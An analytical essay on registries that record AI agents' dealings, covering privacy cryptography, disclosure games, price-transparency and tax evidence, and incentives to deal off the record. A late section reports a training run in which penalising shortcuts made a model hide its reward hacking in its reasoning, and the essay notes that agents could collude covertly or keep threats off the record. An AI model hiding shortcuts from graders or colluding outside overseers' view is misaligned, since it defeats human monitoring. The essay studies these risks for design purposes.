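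Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the guidance for not explaining when hashing makes data anonymous, particularly after *EDPS v SRB*. In that case, the EU's highest court accepted in September 2025 that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone from them. IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) reports that separate guidelines on anonymisation take the ruling into account. The consultation on them ran until 30 October, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), so the details may still change.

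Erasure on request could also weaken reputations. In Pei's model, players who could delete their bad entries almost never cooperated over a long life, and a sole trader who could have only the complaints against them erased would be in much the same position. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as for data needed for a legal claim, so a registry could probably keep an unresolved complaint. For everything else, a fixed expiry date for good and bad entries alike would give the registry a retention period it could defend, and fewer people would have a reason to ask for earlier erasure, though they still could.

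### Six ways to reveal less

Even if a shared record stores only hashes, a reader can sometimes work out the original entries by guessing. Suppose an entry states which of 40 airports an airline threatened, on which day of the year, and whether the airport gave in. There are only 40 × 365 × 2 = 29,200 possible entries, and a laptop can hash them all in under a second to find the one that matches. Adding a long secret random number, called a salt, to each entry before hashing prevents this.

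A cryptographic commitment can hide the entry even more thoroughly. In a scheme by the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, the airline publishes

*C* = *g*ᵐ*h*ʳ,

where *m* is the entry written as a number, *r* is a secret random number, and *g* and *h* are public values in a suitable mathematical group. For every other possible entry, some *r* gives the same *C*, so *C* alone reveals nothing about *m*. But as long as nobody knows how *g* and *h* are related, the airline has no practical way to find such an *r* and claim later that it recorded something else. If the airline deletes both *m* and *r*, the EDPB considers the remaining commitment useless for recovering or recognising the data.

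Selective disclosure lets an agent prove one fact from a record without revealing the rest. A registry can sign a credential that contains a separate salted hash of each fact. The agent shows the credential with the facts it wants to share and their salts, and the reader checks those facts by recomputing their hashes. Dangol suggests that an agent could prove in this way how many tasks it had completed, and how well, without naming its counterparts.

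A zero-knowledge proof can answer a question about a record without revealing any entry. Suppose a registry signs a sorted list of the identifiers that have unpaid judgments: 12, 31, 58 and 90. An agent with identifier 44 could prove it isn't on the list by showing that 31 and 58 are neighbours there, but this would reveal all three numbers. With a zero-knowledge proof, the agent can show that it has a valid identifier between two neighbours while keeping the numbers hidden, so the reader learns only that the agent has no unpaid judgments on record. The proof would still be valid if the agent had harmed others who never complained. The EDPB mentions such proofs as a way to reduce risks, provided that organisations test them carefully.

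Escrow suits cases where an authority may need the full messages. The agents encrypt their conversation and divide the key among trustees. To let any two of five trustees recover the key, the agents can represent it as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, then give each trustee a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two trustees can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key. The encrypted messages should stay outside the permanent log because the EDPB warns that even the best encryption will eventually become breakable. An agent's next counterpart learns nothing from escrow unless the authority publishes what it finds.

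Delaying the release of records protects plans that soon go out of date. TRACE delays publishing the exact sizes of large bond trades. With a six-month delay, a rival would not see the manufacturer's February trial orders until August, after the switch was over. But a supplier negotiating in March would also be unable to see a threat made in February.

A registry could publish aggregate totals instead of individual entries. A total for the whole industry doesn't identify a bully, so the registry would have to publish one for each agent or principal, such as five upheld complaints in 400 dealings. Small totals can reveal who complained. If an agent has two counterparts and one complaint, the counterpart that didn't complain knows who did.

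| Method | What people learn | Whom they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Salted hash or commitment | Everyone learns that an entry exists, and anyone given the original can check it | Whoever keeps the originals |
| Selective disclosure | The chosen reader learns the chosen facts | The issuer of the credential |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The reader learns one answer | The registry that keeps the list, and whoever issues identifiers |
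| Escrow | The authority learns everything once the trustees open it | The trustees and the authority |
| Delayed release | Everyone learns the published details later | The keeper, not to leak them early |
| Aggregates | Everyone learns the totals | Whoever compiles them |

### Who chooses the question

Selective disclosure can recreate split reputations if the agent decides which credentials to show. An agent that bullied five of its 40 counterparts could present genuine credentials from the other 35.

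US import records suggest that firms hide their identities to avoid scrutiny. *Redacted Identities in Shipment Records* found that about 16% of US shipment records from 2013 to 2023 had hidden identities. Redactions were more likely for shipments from countries with a high risk of forced labour and a weak government response. They also increased for cotton and clothing shipments affected by allegations of forced labour in production. Some importers have real trade secrets to protect, however, so a customer can't treat every redaction as an admission of wrongdoing.

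In theory, readers should be able to identify a bully by its refusal to share its record. Agents with perfect records would disclose them, then agents with nearly perfect records would do the same to distinguish themselves from worse ones, until only the worst stayed silent. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews several reasons why this can fail. For example, disclosure may hurt the agent that discloses, or the reader may not know whether the other agent is able to prove anything, so a new agent can look the same as a bully hiding its record.

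A fixed question leaves much less room for selective disclosure. Before any negotiation, every agent would have to use the registry's full record to answer the same question, such as "Does your principal have any unpaid judgments?", and counterparts would treat a refusal as a yes. The agent couldn't choose a more flattering question or leave out bad dealings. The question has to cover the principal and all its subsidiaries, or a company would answer under whichever name had a clean record. It should also be the same for everyone, because a counterpart who could ask anything could work out the whole record through a series of narrow questions.

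### Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitments

Even an honest firm may refuse to prove something if the proof would expose something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries that are close to war over territory. Country 1 offers a split but doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it offers less than a strong country 2 would accept, and a strong country 2 goes to war. Country 2 could let inspectors see its army, but they would also discover its weak point, which is equally likely to be in either of two places. Country 1 won't launch a sneak attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, but it would attack if it knew the right place. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens.

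DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side choose a commitment device, such as a computer program, that can read the other side's device and then determine what to reveal and how to act. Country 2's device can admit the inspectors if country 1's device has committed to an agreed split and to no sneak attack, and otherwise reveal nothing and punish country 1. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where no side could do better without another doing worse.

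An airport has a similar problem when an airline threatens it. The airport's log proves the threat, but also shows how far the airport was prepared to cut its fees. Its agent could share the log with a second airport's agent only if the second agent's program was committed to using it to judge the airline and not to set fees.

The theorem covers both fair and lopsided outcomes, so it doesn't guarantee that agents will use these devices well. A bully might set its device to reveal its record only to counterparts that had committed to overlook it. To prevent this, counterparts would still have to refuse those terms.

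There are also practical obstacles, because each side has to show that the program it shared controls its behaviour, and the program may contain the secrets it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest letting copies of the two agents inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out something the other side's device refused to disclose. In their view, neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time were transparent enough to meet the theorem's assumptions in practice.

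### Danish concrete prices rose after publication

Secret prices can protect buyers as well as sellers. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, studied what happened when Denmark's competition authority ended price secrecy for ready-mixed concrete. Concrete starts to harden within about two hours, so lorries rarely carry it more than 20 miles, and a typical customer had fewer than five plants to choose from. Sellers posted list prices but gave large confidential discounts.

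In October 1993 the authority decided to publish the prices firms actually charged, hoping that buyers would shop around. It collected invoice prices for two standard grades from 18 plants in three regions. Roughly once a quarter, with a delay of about three months, it published each plant's list price, its average invoice price, and the average for its five cheapest sales.

Average prices for the two grades rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%. The first figures came out on 8 April. Prices around Aarhus rose by 20% to 25% between April and July. Plants there had previously charged up to 30% above or below the local average, but by the end of the study they were within about 2% to 4% of it, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

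Albaek and colleagues considered whether a recovery in construction could explain the increase. Concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994 but remained below its 1991 level. In 1987, when production was more than 50% higher than in 1994, the plants had used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages hardly changed, and cement became cheaper. However, the study had no comparison region without publication and no data from before January 1994, so the recovery may account for part of the rise. Weaker competition still seems the best explanation, given the timing and the way prices converged. The authority stopped publishing in December 1996.

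A textbook model shows why the three-month delay may not have helped buyers. Suppose *n* sellers charge the same high price and share the profit equally. If one secretly undercuts the others, it takes the whole profit for *T* months, until they notice and start a price war that leaves nobody with any profit. Let *δ* be the value today of one unit of profit earned next month. Undercutting doesn't pay as long as

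*δ*ᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

With four sellers and a *δ* of 0.97, this holds if the others notice within nine months. Publication after three months is therefore early enough to keep prices high, but a seller would gain from a discount that stayed secret for a year.

US bond trading became cheaper after TRACE began publishing prices, so transparency doesn't always harm customers. The results probably differed because TRACE hides dealers' names, while the Danish figures named individual plants in local markets with very few sellers. A price feed that named AI agents could be riskier still, since agents could match a rival's discount within seconds, leaving the rival little to gain from offering one.

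Leaving out prices doesn't remove every risk of collusion. Sellers that had secretly divided up their customers could use a list of dealings to catch anyone who poached another's customers. Suppliers could also misuse a registry of threats. A buyer who says "cut your price or I'll go elsewhere" is usually just competing, but suppliers could report this as an ultimatum and jointly refuse to serve the buyer. Even the airline's threat to move its flights might be ordinary competition if it had a better airport to move them to. A registry would need a narrow definition of an offence and someone other than the suppliers to apply it.

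### Fields that are cheap to share

A shared record could leave out prices, quantities, products, counterparts' names and exact times, and still tell the next counterpart what it most needs to know. It would hold five fields for each upheld complaint:

- the principal's lasting identifier
- the kind of conduct, from a short fixed list
- the outcome, such as whether the target gave in, whether the principal carried out its threat and whether it has paid any damages
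- the quarter in which it happened
- a commitment to the evidence, which the registry keeps elsewhere and can delete

Dealings without a complaint wouldn't appear publicly. The registry could number them privately to reveal gaps, and an agent could prove in zero knowledge that its record had no gaps. Whoever judges a complaint would still need to see the price and the earlier messages. Readers would see only the finding, so they would have to trust the judge's view of whether the other side had provoked the threat.

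With these fields, a rival could not see that the manufacturer had moved from supplier A to supplier B, but a supplier about to negotiate with the manufacturer would see any upheld complaint about a threat. If the manufacturer had only a few suppliers, people in the industry might still guess which one had complained. The registry could make guessing harder by giving the year instead of the quarter.

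## Incentives to deal off the record

A record with only five fields reveals less that honest companies would want to keep private, but two agents can still avoid it by using an unlogged connection, or their principals could negotiate by phone.

A recorded dealing lets a party complain if the other side misbehaves, can come with payment protection such as refunds, and adds to the party's good standing with later counterparts. Let *R*, *M* and *G* be what these three benefits are worth to it. Secrecy is worth *S*, which can include plain convenience. If the authorities discover an unrecorded dealing with probability *d* and then impose a penalty of *F*, the expected penalty is *dF*. A party prefers to stay on the record if

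*R* + *M* + *G* > *S* − *dF*.

Two agents will both willingly stay on the record only if this condition holds for each of them. If it fails for both, they will deal off the record. If it fails for only one, that agent has to persuade, pay or force the other to go off the record with it.

### A threat and a shared secret

Suppose the airline wants to threaten the airport off the record. The chance of discovery is 5% and the penalty is 40 units for each side, so each expects to lose 2 units by leaving the record. In a contrasting case, the airline and the airport both want to hide an agreement to keep a rival airline out of the best slots.

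| | Airline | Airport |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying on the record (*R* + *M* + *G*) | 5 | 8 |
| Expected penalty for leaving (*dF*) | 2 | 2 |
| Value of secrecy, hidden threat | 12 | 0 |
| **Net gain from leaving, hidden threat** | 5 | −10 |
| Value of secrecy, hidden agreement | 12 | 13 |
| **Net gain from leaving, hidden agreement** | 5 | 3 |

The airline can't pay the airport enough to hide the threat, because the airport would want at least 10 and the airline gains only 5. The airport's agent can keep the talks on the record by ignoring messages that arrive any other way. This would work even without a penalty, because the airline would then gain 7 from hiding the threat, which is less than the 8 the airport would lose.

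Both sides gain from hiding the agreement, so they deal off the record. Secrecy is worth 25 to them together and the record is worth 13, so their expected penalties must total more than 12 to keep them on the record. With a 5% chance of discovery, that takes a fine of more than 120 each, three times the original fine. A fine of 110 would deter the airport, but the airline could pay it to deal off the record anyway. If the chance of discovery were only 1%, the fine would have to exceed 600 each.

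The hidden threat is easier to prevent than the hidden agreement because the airline needs the airport's cooperation, and the airport can report the attempt. Nobody who knows about the agreement has a reason to report it. The two sides lose the right to complain if one of them breaks it, but companies that deal with each other every week can punish a broken promise themselves.

However, the airport will refuse to deal off the record only if it has a better alternative. Suppose a recorded deal with the airline is worth 30 to a small airport, so an unrecorded one is worth 20. If the airline will talk only by phone, the airport has to choose between 20 and nothing, and it will accept the unrecorded deal.

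An airline might pressure a small airport into dealing off the record by threatening to cut its flights. Penalizing both sides then protects the airline, because the airport can't report the threat without admitting that it broke the rule too. *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe Should Be Treated as Legal* (Basu, 2011) addresses a similar problem, in which officials demand bribes for services that people should get anyway. It proposes keeping it illegal to take such a bribe but making it legal to pay one, so that payers can safely report it. *Letting the Briber Go Free* (Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2014) tested the idea in a laboratory experiment and found that it could reduce bribery, but that retaliation by officials could weaken the effect. A rule for agents could likewise punish only the side that insisted on dealing off the record, though a small airport might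 still keep quiet for fear of losing its flights.

### Bankers on WhatsApp

US financial firms have to keep their staff's business messages, but many staff sent those messages on personal phones. In December 2021 regulators fined JPMorgan $200 million over this. In September 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, fined a group of firms another $1.1 billion. The derivatives regulator added $710 million, according to ThinkAdvisor's *16 firms must pay 2b over text message violations* (2022). The firms had not kept most of the messages.

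An SEC release in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the SEC's own total since fiscal year 2022 as 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties, or about $24 million per action.

The rule alone had clearly not kept people on approved channels. Reed Smith (2023) notes that in many of the SEC's cases, nearly everyone whose messages investigators sampled had used unapproved channels, at almost all levels of seniority. CFO Dive adds that they included supervisors and senior managers, whom a firm would normally rely on to help enforce the rule. These findings come from firms that regulators were already investigating, so the rest of the industry may have behaved better. Most of the staff probably wanted convenience rather than concealment, and the people they wrote to had little reason to object. This is close to the case where both sides gain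 from dealing off the record.

Regulators also made it cheaper for firms to report themselves. In August 2024 the SEC fined 26 firms a total of $392.75 million. Three had reported themselves and paid $5.5 million, $4.5 million and $1.6 million, according to The 40 Act Blog. The other 23 paid an average of about $16.6 million. Differences in size and conduct may explain part of the gap, but a discount for self-reporting can reveal dealings that no outsider would have found.

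The expected penalty has since fallen, although the duty to keep messages remains. In its April 2026 release, the SEC's new leadership called these cases a misallocation of resources and said they had identified no direct harm to investors. The SEC (2026) now gives priority to fraud and similar misconduct. Its civil penalties of all kinds totaled $343 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, less than the penalties from the single round of message cases in August 2024. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that the SEC may also change the record-keeping rules for brokers. But a later leadership could still punish what firms do today, because most SEC cases have a time limit of five years or longer, as Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025* points out.

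The SEC's criticism of its own cases has some merit, because a fine for missing messages applies whether they were harmless chat or fraud. But if the messages are gone, investigators may never learn which they were. A registry that punished agents for gaps in their records would face the same criticism.

The bankers also show that a deal can be partly off the record. A firm could book a trade in the usual way while its staff discussed it on their phones. Likewise, the airline could log the halved landing fee but make its threat in a call. It would then keep the benefits of a recorded deal and also gain from secrecy, so only the expected penalty would deter it. In the example, its gain from a hidden threat rises from 5 to 10.

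The airport also has less reason to refuse the call. Suppose 4 of its 8 units come from being able to complain about threats. If it takes the call, it loses those 4 but keeps the other 4, because the payment is on record. Counting the expected penalty, it ends up 6 units worse off instead of 10.

### Buyers who want a receipt

Tax authorities have studied hidden dealings for much longer. The US Internal Revenue Service estimated how much income people misreported in 2014 to 2016, depending on what others had told it about that income:

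| Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Wages, which employers report and withhold tax from | 1% |
| Income that others report in full but don't withhold tax from, such as dividends | 6% |
| Income that others report in part, such as gains on investments | 15% |
| Income that others report little or not at all, such as a sole trader's takings | 55% |

These estimates don't prove that reporting causes honesty, since people who want to evade tax may choose cash businesses. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) provides better evidence from an experiment with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and left the other half alone. The audits found that taxpayers had evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others report, but on around 40% of the income that only the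 taxpayer reports.

The next year, the authority sent letters to a random selection of employees warning of an audit. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more of the income that nobody else reported. They had almost no effect on income that someone else did report, where there was little evasion to deter. For most Danes, then, whether someone else has already reported the income seems to matter more than how honest they feel.

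An employer and a worker could still agree to report a lower wage than the employer pays and share the tax they save. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2016) argues that large firms can't easily do this because any of their many employees could reveal the scheme. Two AI agents may need very few people to keep their secret, so the risk of exposure could deter them less.

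Value-added tax gives a business a reason to insist on a record of what it buys. Suppose a timber yard in Chile, where the rate is 19%, sells a builder wood for 100 plus 19 in tax. With a receipt, the builder can deduct that 19 from the tax on its own sales. Hiding the sale would save the yard 19 but cost the builder 19, so together they would gain nothing. A household can't deduct the tax. If the yard sells to a household without a receipt, it saves 19 and can pass some of that on as a discount.

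*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) tested this with two randomised experiments among more than 400,000 Chilean firms. In the first, the tax authority warned about 100,000 of them that it would watch them more closely. They then paid more tax, mostly on sales to consumers. The warning had less effect on tax from sales between firms, which suggests that receipts were already discouraging evasion there. In the second, the authority told some small firms suspected of evasion that it was about to audit them. Their suppliers then paid more tax, but their customers didn't. This fits the theory, because a firm's receipts for its purchases are evidence of what its suppliers sold.

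The protection fails if the buyer is also hiding its own sales, since it then has little use for the deduction. It also fails at the end of the chain, where households buy. The Brazilian state of São Paulo addressed the latter problem by giving consumers rebates and lottery tickets for their receipts. *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (Naritomi, 2019) estimated that this raised shops' reported sales by at least 21% over four years.

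Like a household, the airport has little reason to record its talks if the record brings it no benefit. A registry could give it a reason by offering a lower membership fee, faster payment or better insurance for each negotiation it logs in full. The benefit has to depend on logging the messages as well as the final price, because otherwise the airline could still make its threat by phone.

### A penalty that made shortcuts less visible

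A penalty can change what people write down more than what they do, and an AI training run at Google offers an analogy. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

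Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. If those signs track the true number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change.

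This is only an analogy, because the result concerns one model's reasoning during training, and no second agent had to agree to anything. But a registry that penalised agents only for what appears in their logs would create a similar incentive, since an agent could avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by writing less. Agents might also coordinate covertly within a recorded channel, so that even a complete log looked ordinary.

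### Making the record worth keeping

The simplest remedy is to refuse to hear complaints from anyone who deals off the record. The law merchant did something similar by hearing appeals only from traders who had paid for a query first. This should work well for an agent that pays a stranger in advance, because it has a lot to lose if it can't complain. It does little to restrain the airline, which can carry out its threat to move its flights without a judge's help. It could also hurt the small airport that had no choice but to take the call. The registry could make an exception for victims of threats, but it would have to accept weaker evidence, perhaps only the airport's own notes of the call. A private registry also can't stop anyone from going to court.

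Payment services and insurers could offer more protection for recorded dealings. A payment service could release money only when both sides show a log receipt, and an insurer could refuse to cover losses from unrecorded dealings. In the example of the hidden agreement, more than 4 extra units of protection for each side would keep both on the record, as tripling the fine would. The protection also works whether or not anyone discovers the agreement.

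However, this only works if the two sides would lose the protection by dealing off the record. If they can log the sale and hide the conversation, they keep it. A payment service could ask for the messages that led to the price, and an auditor might then question why the airport offered the full fee on Monday and half on Tuesday with no messages in between. But the two sides could invent a few messages to fill the gap. Large companies may not care much about insurance either, since they can cover their own losses.

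Counterparts could also refuse to deal with agents that don't log their dealings, much as browsers reject certificates without log receipts. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn others against dealing with agents that lack certain safeguards. The first airports to require logging would lose some flights, but if most required it, an airline that refused would have few places to fly.

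Refusal also affects only the agent's own dealings. The airport's software can check that the airline's agent is logging their negotiation, but not whether it has unrecorded dealings elsewhere. Chan and colleagues note that it might be impractical or invasive to certify whether an agent has interacted with one particular other agent. Proving that an agent has had no secret dealings with anyone would be even harder.

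Chan and colleagues also propose agent channels, which separate agents' traffic with an online service from everyone else's. A channel could be, for example, a special interface for agents or a reserved block of internet addresses. The service could require an ID from every agent using the channel and monitor the channel for problems. If harmful instructions began to spread from agent to agent, the service could close the channel without cutting off its human customers. It could also log every message, though the proposal doesn't depend on that.

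Agents would have a practical reason to use such a channel, because the service could let them send more requests per minute, answer them faster and spare them from navigating pages designed for people. An airport that sells thousands of small parking slots or cargo bookings a day could attract most agents this way, because speed matters to them. The airport would be adding a fourth benefit to the left-hand side of the inequality instead of relying on penalties.

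Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if few agents use the channel, whoever monitors it will miss incidents elsewhere, and that it may be hard to tell agents from ordinary software, especially when an agent writes a program to make its requests. They think some ordinary software in the channel would do little harm, since the same rules would apply to it. They also warned in 2025 that the opportunity to attract agents to the channel might not last, because agents had trouble with websites built for people but could soon learn to use them. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so easier navigation is probably a weaker incentive to use the channel now.

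Agent channels also miss dealings between agents that connect directly to each other, because a service can separate only the traffic that reaches it. The channels' higher limits and faster replies matter little in a negotiation that happens once a year. An airline that wants to threaten an airport over next year's landing fees can use the fast channel for its daily bookings and make the threat by telephone.
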